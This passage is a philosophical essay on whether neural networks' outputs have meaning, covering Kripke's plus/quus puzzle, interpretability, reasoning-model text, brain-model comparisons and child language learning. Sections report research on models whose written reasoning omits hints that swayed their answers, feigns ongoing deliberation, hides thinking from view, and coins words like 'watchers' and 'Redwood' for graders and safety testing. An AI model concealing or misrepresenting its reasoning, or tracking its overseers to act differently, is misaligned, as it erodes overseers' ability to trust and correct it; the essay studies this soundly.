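Saul Kripke made addition the subject of a related argument in 1982, in a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that Lucie has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, going by what she has always meant by "plus", the answer should be 5, because she meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

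x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic agrees that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what fact about Lucie makes it true that she meant plus and not quus. Her past answers don't make it true, because they are correct on both interpretations. If she says that she learned to add by counting two piles together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, since she has counted only small piles. She has in fact added numbers larger than 57, but the sceptic can choose a higher limit, because everybody has done only finitely many sums.

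She could say that she was always disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry a 1 in long sums, it doesn't follow that by "plus" she means a function that leaves it out. Her dispositions determine what she will say, whereas the meaning of "plus" should determine what she ought to say. Kripke's solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, was that nothing about Lucie alone makes it true that she means plus. We say she does because she belongs to a community whose members check and correct one another's sums.

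The same puzzle arises for a network. Suppose that engineers train one on all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56:

| Numbers | In the training data? | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 30 | Yes | 42 | 42 |
| 56 and 56 | Yes | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | No | 125 | 5 |

Plus and quus agree on every training example, so they lead to the same penalties and changes to the weights. If other engineers had wanted a network for quus and used these examples in the same order with the same starting weights, they would have built the same network. If the network answers 125 to the new question, that fits plus, but also a function that differs from plus only for numbers above 1,000. If it answers 5, it may be making a mistake in addition or computing quus correctly.

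Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that this affects how researchers should test language models. They found that models nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths used in training failed abruptly on longer ones. They also gave models an explicit rule for adding one digit at a time. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 right and Llama-3.1-70B got none.

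Barman and colleagues take the abrupt failure to be what Kripke's example of plus and quus would lead us to expect. But Kripke's sceptic would ask the same question about a network that had never got a sum wrong. And a person who loses track in a 35-digit sum may still mean addition by "plus". The experiments are better evidence that these models haven't learned a reliable procedure for addition than that their "plus" means something else. The models are all much weaker than the leading chatbots of 2026.

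### Whether the weights settle it

Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about Karl, though he admitted that the task wasn't realistic. Chalmers points out that it is much more realistic for a network, since engineers can read all of its weights. Interpreters might therefore do better with a network than with Lucie.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes the most detailed attempt with addition. The researchers trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in this case with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. On such a clock, 68 plus 57 is 12, because the hand moves 125 steps and passes the top once. The researchers found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles using rules from trigonometry such as this one:

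cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w determines how far the hand turns for each step. The network uses five values of w at once. When the researchers replaced parts of the network with this calculation, it performed as well as before, and sometimes better.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adds that such a network first memorises its training sums, then gradually develops the general method, and then loses the memorised answers as training continues. A network that has memorised the sums and one that calculates them give the same answers to the training examples, but their weights differ. So the weights provide evidence that can't be found in a list of past answers. If the calculation with angles accounts for everything the network does, the network has no hidden exception for numbers above 56.

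But the weights may not have a single correct description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation on simple logical tasks. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network by the field's usual standards. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that different training settings led networks to do clock arithmetic in different ways.

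Even a single agreed description would cover only what the network does. Suppose that a fault changes a few weights and the network starts to give 5 as the answer to 68 plus 57. The new weights fully explain the new answer, but they don't show that it is wrong. We call it a mistake because the engineers wanted clock arithmetic, and the sceptic can then ask what made it true that they meant clock arithmetic. Similarly, we could use a complete map of Lucie's brain to predict when she will forget to carry the 1, but not to show that she ought to have carried it.

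Barman and colleagues think people and models differ if Kripke was right that correction by a community is what matters. Other people keep holding a speaker to the rule, whereas a model in a test faces only a fixed list of answers. The difference is smaller for a chatbot in everyday use. If it says that 68 plus 57 is 5, the user can object, and it will probably apologise and answer 125. But the correction usually doesn't change its weights, so the next user may have to repeat it.

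## Whether a model's written reasoning means what it says

Many models, called reasoning models, now work through a problem in words, often at great length, before giving a short answer. Users can object to the answer, but they rarely correct the reasoning. The models don't write it for a reader, though each new token depends on it, much as a person's next step in a long sum depends on the steps she has already written down.

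### Reward for the answer alone

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks only the final answer. Training then makes everything the model wrote in its successful attempts slightly more probable, including words that contributed nothing. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) compares this to an athlete continuing to wear red socks after winning a few games in them.

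Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, describe what this training rewards with a formula:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer, z is a possible reasoning text, and the sum is over all such texts. Suppose a model sometimes writes clear English and sometimes garbled English, and reaches the correct answer 80 per cent of the time with either. Its chance of a reward is then 0.8 however often it writes garbled English, so the reward doesn't favour clear text.

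Sullivan and Koller prove that a model trained by reward can move arbitrarily far from human writing without losing reward. Training a model to imitate sample texts limits how far it can move. Sullivan and Koller also trained small models on school mathematics and asked other models to guess each answer from parts of the reasoning text. For two of the three kinds of model, the text was harder to follow after training by reward than after training by imitation. The exception was Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems.

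These results don't yet show that any word has changed its meaning. Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift depends on the probability the model assigns to texts that people would write. A model that replaced every "so" with "hence" would drift by this measure, but its sentences would mean the same as before.

One of their examples raises the question of meaning more directly. A small model working out a bill for dog grooming writes about the cost of the dog, which the problem never mentions. One could understand this in three ways:

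- The words mean nothing, and the model produces them only because such text tends to come before correct answers.
- The words have their ordinary meaning and are false, either about the dog or as a record of how the model reached its answer.
- The words have acquired a new meaning, so that in this model's text "the cost of the dog" refers to the grooming bill.

People also use words loosely like this. A groomer might say "the poodle is sixty dollars" when she means that she charges sixty dollars to groom it. But she could explain what she meant if a customer thought the dog was for sale.

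### Mazes with the wrong working

The best-known evidence that a model's written reasoning might mean nothing comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025). In *Beyond Semantics*, they trained models from scratch to solve mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before giving the path, the models had to write out the steps of A*, a standard search method. Each step gives a cell, its distance from the start and an estimate of the distance still to go. The notation is strict enough for a program to check every step.

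The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and solutions but swapped the working between problems. Each maze now came with a record of a search through some other maze. With 500,000 training examples, the results for one type of maze were:

| What the model learned to write | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with valid working |
|---|---|---|
| Only the path | 10.0% | Not applicable |
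| Correct working, then the path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Working from another maze, then the path | 83.3% | 0% |

So irrelevant working helped as much as correct working, and on some unfamiliar mazes it helped more. In a second pair of models, trained on mazes with loops, the one with swapped working solved 95.4 per cent of mazes of a new, cave-like type, compared with 62.1 per cent for the one with correct working.

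Performance first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped examples grew. *Beyond Semantics* concludes that the working has to be consistent rather than correct. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) similarly suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may be what helps.

Rewarding correct paths didn't reliably make the working more accurate either. The model that had learned correct working on mazes with loops went from solving 56.2 per cent of such mazes to solving 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct solutions with valid working fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

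This is strong evidence that intermediate text can be useful without being true. Whether it can be useful without meaning anything depends on the theory of meaning. The people who devised the notation gave it a meaning, which is why the checking program can detect that a step leads into a wall. If that is enough for the steps to have meaning, the swapped steps are meaningful but false. On a teleosemantic theory, however, the steps would have content about the maze only if their function were to carry information about it. Training never selected them for that in the swapped models, so they would have no such content.

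The result is harder to apply to models that reason in English. These models learned words that people had used to talk about things, whereas the maze models learned only a notation. Valmeekam and colleagues also report broadly similar results from retraining Qwen3 8B, which already knew English. That shows such a model can learn to write irrelevant steps, but not that the steps it ordinarily writes are irrelevant. Even among the maze models, the one in the table trained on correct working nearly always wrote valid steps when it found a path.

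### Hints that go unmentioned

In other experiments, researchers assume that the words have their usual meaning and test whether they accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning text mentioned it. The text mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. When models learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

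In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked them 498 questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the suggested answer.

The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, as judged by another model, Claude Sonnet 4. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate was only 35.5 per cent when the hint was the supposed earlier answer, but 79.4 per cent when it came from a stolen answer key.

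The rates depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same texts gave an average of 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice Chen's figure, and Young thinks this may be partly because his hints were more explicit. Both experiments still found many cases where a hint changed the answer but the text didn't mention it.

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer without saying anything false. Suppose a model reads that a professor favours B, then writes "This enzyme breaks down starch, so the answer is B." The sentence is about an enzyme and may be true. It is misleading only if a reader takes it as a full account of why the model chose B. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning a hint like this.

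Some written reasoning does seem to give a false impression of how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes work on "reasoning theater", in which researchers examined a model's internal activity and found that it had settled on an answer early but kept writing as though it were still deciding. If such a model writes "I'm not sure yet", the sentence seems meaningful but false.

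The written text may also cover only part of the model's thinking. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reports that Astra does more of its thinking out of human view than earlier models. If so, the text would be an incomplete account even if every sentence in it were true, but incompleteness doesn't make the sentences meaningless.

### People who misreport their reasons

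People also give false accounts of their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers judged four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

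In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

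The man's sentence "I like earrings" has its usual meaning in English, and it may even have been true of him, although it can't explain his choice. For the same reason, the hint experiments are poor evidence that a model's sentences lack meaning.

Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would. A model may do something similar if it has learned from text how people usually explain themselves. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of carrying the 1. Inside the network, the researchers found one pathway that estimated the total and another that computed the last digit.

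This is closer to the human experiments than the hint tests are, because the model gave its explanation after the answer. A reasoning model writes its reasoning first, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut short or altered the reasoning of earlier Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Where the effect is large, the reasoning is more like a sum done on paper than a shopper's explanation, because the written figures help produce the result even if the person never describes how she did the sum.

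The comparison also fails when it comes to sincerity. The shoppers believed what they said about their reasons, and the man with the photograph presumably did too. To call a model's false account sincere, we would have to show that the model has beliefs about its own reasoning, and the false account doesn't show that. The human experiments explain how a sentence can be both meaningful and false, but that explanation assumes the speaker has beliefs.

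### New uses for "watchers" and "Redwood"

Most of the evidence for new meanings comes from OpenAI's models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked certain words through part of o3's training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare in the model's reasoning early on. Later they became more common and more often referred to something outside the story in the prompt, such as the model's grader.

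The change to "watchers" is modest, since people also use the word for those who might be checking on them. The change to "Redwood" seems larger. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5 seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to safety or testing. The name may have become a general term, as "hoover" did for vacuum cleaners.

GPT-5 might instead have wrongly attributed the tests to Redwood Research. "Redwood" would then still refer to that organization, because on Kripke's account of names such a mistake doesn't change what a name refers to. The sentences would simply be false. One could test this by checking whether the model also writes "Redwood" about tests that it correctly attributes to somebody else.

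In other, much stranger passages, OpenAI's models have repeated words such as "illusions", "overshadow" and "disclaim" many times in a row. 1a3orn considers several explanations. The words may belong to a new and more efficient language, in which case removing them should make the answers much worse. They may instead be accidental by-products, which could be removed with little harm. They may also help the model break out of a repetitive line of thought.

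Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 experiment by Arun Jose in which removing unreadable passages made models perform considerably worse. They infer that the models could still read the passages. The result doesn't establish this, because a passage could help a model without containing information about the problem, just as a walk can help a person solve one. The swapped maze working was also useful, though it contained no information about the maze being solved.

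Sullivan and Koller also argue that if a model wrote the mistaken reasoning that people typically produce on a hard problem and then gave the correct answer, its interpretation of the reasoning must have drifted. But the model could have reached the answer some other way, while the written reasoning kept its usual meaning, just as a student may copy down the wrong working beside the right answer.

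Some odd text in a model's reasoning is ordinary human shorthand. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* examines DeepSeek V3.2, which shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and drops small words late in its reasoning. "Dg" takes two tokens and "Dog" takes one, which suggests that the model has not invented a more efficient language. The model also made a mistake in Chinese that people make when they type by sound and pick the wrong character. It seems to be copying the way people write hurried notes, so the simplest assumption is that its abbreviations mean what people's do.

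In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied where models get the word "wait", which they often write before rechecking a step. They examined 18 models trained by reward from starting models that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the 18 began using "wait" regularly. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using it when developers trained them on samples of reasoning text. Models therefore generally seem to learn the word from text rather than invent it during reward training.

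Training with rewards can still change how a model uses "wait". In the open model OLMo-3, the word rose from 4.9 to 12.4 occurrences per thousand tokens during such training. Kou and colleagues tested whether the word was linked to errors by giving the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error added. Before the training, the model wrote "wait" soon after 47.1 per cent of the solutions with an error and 19.9 per cent of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent. The model wrote the word more often in both cases, and its connection with errors became slightly stronger.

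That connection could be like the one between spots and measles, which Grice distinguished from the meaning of words. But the model learned the word from people who used it to interrupt themselves, and still uses it in much the same circumstances, so there is little reason to think its meaning has changed.

New meanings are easier to establish when several speakers share them. ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí* describes an experiment by the New York laboratory Emergence in which AI agents exchanged messages for days. A model made by Anthropic wrote that a paper "ate three cold hands", which the researchers took to mean that three independent reviewers had checked it. Other agents adopted new expressions like this. Like a person, an agent could then be misunderstood if it used one differently from the rest.

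Private reasoning text has no such community. Sullivan and Koller trained several copies of the same starting model by reward. The two kinds of model whose text became harder to follow were also worse at following one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation. If "the cost of the dog" had taken on a new meaning in one of these models, it would have done so in that model alone, and it is hard to say what would count as using the phrase wrongly.

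## Which differences between brains and networks matter

Networks differ from people in many ways besides lacking a community that could correct their private reasoning. Cappelen and Dever describe three broad differences. The units in a network are not living cells, and they differ from brain cells in number, arrangement and how they respond to feedback. Networks lack our emotions and sensory experiences, and arguably our beliefs and desires, although they calculate faster and more accurately than we do. Networks also have no childhood, so they don't learn a language the way people do.

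A large difference between brains and networks can have nothing to do with meaning. Cappelen and Dever give the example of Jones, who sees a snake and not just a thin shape with coloured bands. An externalist might explain this by the fact that Jones's ancestors survived because they could recognise snakes. Networks have no such ancestors, but perhaps meaning requires only a history that favoured recognising snakes, which training could provide. However, Cappelen and Dever warn that if philosophers remove too many human details from a theory, all that will be left is the claim that meaning depends on some relation to the outside world, which would be too vague to explain anything.

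Looking at people who lack a feature can show whether meaning requires it. Deaf people can sign, so meaning doesn't require a voice, and blind people's colour words have meaning too. This method is limited because a network may lack a combination of many features that no person lacks all at once.

### What has changed since 2021

Cappelen and Dever also compared people with AI systems on six more specific points. People create AI systems deliberately, and many of these systems apply only a few concepts. The systems' boundaries are unclear, their outputs vary in kind, and each has a fixed job. They also often combine opaque parts with transparent ones.

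The points about few concepts and fixed jobs are the most outdated. Cappelen and Dever had in mind an image program that could apply only "cat" and "dog", and only to photographs. SmartCredit is still like this, but a single chatbot can now discuss cats, poetry and tax law, examine photographs, write programs and operate other software. This range of uses makes a chatbot's outputs harder to interpret in one respect. SmartCredit's "high risk" has to be about lending, because the bank uses it only for that. A chatbot has many uses, so what "risk" means in its output depends more on the conversation.

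Agents are also easier to interpret, because they act as well as write. An agent might write that the 9:15 train is the cheapest and then buy a ticket for it. The purchase is evidence of what the sentence meant, as Karl's umbrella was evidence of what "talu" meant.

The point about mixed parts still holds. Cappelen and Dever describe a short program that prints "5009 is a prime number" after checking that no whole number from 2 to 5008 divides 5009 evenly. If we grant that its symbols stand for numbers, its procedure explains why its output is about being prime. A chatbot can run a program like this and report the result, so part of the explanation of its answer is transparent even though the network isn't. People still create chatbots, but they no longer choose the individual sentences. The unclear boundaries are a bigger problem now than they were in 2021.

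### Feedback, memory and learning during use

In a single computation, a language model passes information through its layers in order, from first to last. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one area of the brain may carry out a similar sequence of steps over time. The paper also suggests that a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, might resemble the brain more closely.

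The missing feedback matters less once a model starts writing, because each new token becomes part of its input. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that the model also keeps results from its earlier computations. For every token, whether the user's or its own, it stores vectors that indicate what kind of information is available and vectors that contain the information. It then draws on whichever of these are relevant when it processes later tokens. When the open model Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it has 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens, 8 in each of its 80 layers for each of the previous 100 tokens.

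These vectors give the model a memory within a conversation, but its weights normally stay the same, so it starts the next conversation with no record of this one unless other software saves notes. This is a striking difference from people, but it doesn't seem to keep the model's outputs from having meaning. Some people with brain damage can't form lasting new memories, but their sentences still mean what they did before the damage, because these people, like the model, had already learned the language.

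### Who is speaking?

A company can run many copies of the same weights and have thousands of conversations at once. A person's sentence has an obvious speaker, but several things could be the speaker of a chatbot's sentence. Beckmann and Butlin discuss these candidates:

- **The model**, meaning the design and the weights. But the model itself doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones.
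- **The hardware.** But one chip can process many conversations at once, and servers in New York, Texas and California might take turns producing the replies in a single conversation.
- **The virtual instance**, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses.
- **The thread**, meaning the whole conversation, even if the company switches to another model halfway through.
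- **The persona**, meaning the character that the model adopts, either in one conversation or across many.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, and he prefers threads because they last through a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance a stronger candidate, mainly because the stored vectors connect the steps of a conversation much more richly than a transcript could. They also consider the two persona-based views serious candidates. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the connections between steps are too thin for any lasting speaker to exist, and that the impression of one is an illusion.

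The truth of some sentences depends on what "I" refers to. If a chatbot writes "I have never discussed this before", the sentence may be true of the virtual instance but false of the model, which has discussed the subject with thousands of other people. "I told you this earlier" may be true of the thread but false of a model that has just taken over the thread. ChatGPT's claim to have read every word of Guinzburg's essays was false whichever of these "I" referred to.

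Most sentences don't contain "I", and "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true whoever says it. A committee can publish a meaningful report even if nobody can say which member is speaking in a given paragraph. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that people recognise Claude by its behaviour without settling any of these questions.

Not knowing who is speaking is a more serious problem if meaning requires the speaker's intentions, since we would have to know whose intentions count. The words might belong to the people who wrote the training text, but *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) reports that an internet search didn't find many of the more striking phrases in its chatbot conversations. It is hard to attribute those phrases to anyone but the chatbots.

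### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Although brains and networks differ in design, researchers can partly predict brain activity from a language model's internal vectors. They record the brain activity of people listening to a story and run the same story through the model. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the brain signal from the model's vector for each word, and test it on parts of the story they held back.

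In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models this way. In one set of recordings, GPT-2 XL explained 100 per cent of the variation that any model could explain, given the noise in the data. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites this result and calls language models the best available models of the brain's language network, but adds that this network is not the whole mind.

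In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues found a serious flaw in the 2021 test. The original researchers had divided the data at random, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both the fitting data and the testing data. Brain activity changes slowly, so it tends to be similar for neighbouring sentences whatever they are about. Hadidi and colleagues built a rival model that used only information about which moments were close together and no information about language. It did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three sets of recordings. When they held back whole passages for testing, the rival's score dropped to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed higher, so the similarity is real but weaker than it had seemed.

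Later studies have used more careful methods. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients listening to a podcast, and held back whole segments of it for testing. Predictions of the signals at 160 electrodes improved with model size up to about 7 billion parameters.

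Goldstein and colleagues asked whether the order of a model's layers matches the order of events in the brain. They recorded brain signals from nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. In part of the frontal lobe important for language, signals shortly after a word began best matched GPT-2 XL's early layers, and later signals best matched its deeper ones. The correlation between a layer's position and the time of its best match was 0.85. It was above 0.9 in two other language areas, but they found no such pattern in an area close to where the brain first processes sound.

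In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether deeper layers match higher areas of the brain. They used scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but they found no steady progression from lower to higher areas through the layers. Vectors that ignored context often did as well as vectors that used it, which suggests that much of the match comes from information about individual words. Hadidi and colleagues, however, found that such context-free vectors consistently did worse on their recordings.

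Only a small part of a model's activity seems necessary for these predictions. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) reports that 1 to 3 per cent of the dimensions of a model's vectors predicted brain activity as well as the full vectors did. These weren't the directions in which the vectors varied most. But *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori and Kay, 2026) reports that a model's most general features explained brain responses best, which Lepori and Kay take as evidence of a real correspondence. The two results are hard to compare because the researchers defined a model's main features differently.

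*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most sceptical result. Jia applied much stricter tests to 146 comparisons between models and brains, and simpler explanations accounted for every comparison. But some of these tests may be too strict. When Jia used one person's brain recordings in place of a model to match another person's, the recordings also failed one of the tests.

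Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a model's states have the same content as a listener's. The two women who each have a neighbour called Anna could have identical brains. A model that predicted one woman's brain activity perfectly would then also predict the other's, even though the women are thinking about different people. And a good prediction may show only that the model and the brain respond to the same story. Jia could predict some brain signals from the loudness of the recording, even though loudness isn't about anything.

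An internalist can reject the example of the two Annas and say that similar inner states do have similar content. But internalists usually care about how concepts relate to one another, and predicting brain activity from a few dozen dimensions doesn't show that the model relates its concepts as a person does. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* also found that GPT-2 XL's vectors were worst at explaining brain responses that involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense.

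### What children hear and what models read

Children learn from far less language than models do. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Developers routinely train even open models on trillions of words, more than 25,000 times as many.

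The gap remains large for older learners. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the roughly 100 million words a child has encountered by age 13 with the roughly 230 billion a small research model was trained on. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the total for a college-age person at about 350 million. It warns that such comparisons can mislead, because people hear words in a rich setting and the models receive only text.

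Children also become faster at learning words. In Frank's model, the odds that a child of age t says a particular word grow in proportion to:

t^κ

Each hour of listening helps as much as the last if κ is 1, and later hours help more if it is higher. Using parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, Frank estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3. As a child went from 20 to 22 months old, the odds would rise by 10 per cent if κ were 1, but would become about 2.7 times as high if it were 10.6. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" during a trip to the zoo. When Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, their κ stayed close to 1.

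Slow learning does not seem to deprive a word of meaning. If a child needed a million examples to learn "book", her word would still mean book. The difference in speed matters more if it comes from a difference in method. Frank suggests that older children learn faster partly because they use grammar and what they know about speakers to infer what a new word means. Philosophers who think meaning depends on intentions could argue that a model that skips these inferences lacks something essential to meaning. But chatbots can also use a new word correctly after seeing it once in a prompt, as GPT-4 did with names it had just introduced.

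Researchers have tried to make the comparison fairer by giving models less text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the latest round of a competition whose main categories limit training text to 10 million or 100 million words. But according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), models in the competition may go through the text ten times, so a model given 100 million words could process a billion. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on the speech that individual children heard. It concludes that the content and structure of the speech matter as well as the amount, and that future work should include what the children saw.

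In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore on his head, together with the words people said around him. From this part of one child's experience, the network learned to connect some of those words with the right kinds of objects, which is the link between words and things that Bender and Koller's octopus lacked. But the network only received the recordings, while the child could reach for a ball, throw it, and see what his parents did next.

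The order of learning differs too. A baby recognises her mother and handles cups long before she says "mummy" or "cup", so she can attach the words to things she already knows. Developers usually train a chatbot mainly on text, and any inner state it has for cups forms partly because it helps to predict sentences about them. This difference doesn't affect the causal chain that connects the word "cup" to cups, but on a teleosemantic theory it could affect what the chatbot's inner state represents.

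Children and models also receive different kinds of correction. Pre-training corrects a model's predictions toward what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. When a child points at a horse and says "dog", her father can correct her because he sees the horse. Her words also have practical results, since asking for milk usually gets her milk. Adding conversation or rewards to a small model's training doesn't necessarily close this gap. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough.

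### Differences and theories of meaning

How much a difference matters depends on which theory of meaning is right. The table shows how three differences would affect the meaning of a network's outputs under each theory.

| Source of meaning | Different material and wiring | Different learning, with little or no contact with things | Many copies and an unclear speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers and users | Irrelevant: people can lend meaning to any device that works | Irrelevant if people can still use the outputs | Changes it if users give copies different jobs |
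| The producer's intentions | Removes it if such a network can't have intentions | Removes it if training produces only a habit of predicting text | Changes it: someone must decide whose intentions count |
| Public language | Irrelevant if the system still selects words | Irrelevant: the words come from people who knew the language | Changes "I" but few other words |
| Causal chains | Irrelevant: the chain can pass through anything | Irrelevant for words taken from people | Changes names that a model coins in one conversation |
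| Training on labelled cases | Irrelevant: the labels connect output and property | Changes it: other cases could connect the output to another property | Irrelevant until someone retrains a copy |
| Selected function | Irrelevant: what counts is why a state has persisted | Removes content about the world if training selects only for predicting text, and otherwise may change it | Irrelevant: copies inherit their functions |
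| Conceptual role | Changes it if the wiring produces different relations among concepts | Changes it: the concepts have weaker links to sight and movement | Irrelevant if the copies have the same relations |
| Best interpretation | Irrelevant if only behaviour counts | Changes it if the best interpretation must credit the system with knowledge | Changes it: copies may seem to have conflicting beliefs |

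Searle would disagree with most of the column on material and wiring, because he thinks running a program isn't enough to give anything meaning of its own.

In the table, the difference in how brains and networks learn removes meaning only if training teaches a network nothing beyond predicting text. That was a reasonable worry about GPT-2, but it applies less to agents that developers also train to complete tasks. Such training could give a network something more like a goal, although success at a task doesn't by itself show that the network intends its readers to believe anything.
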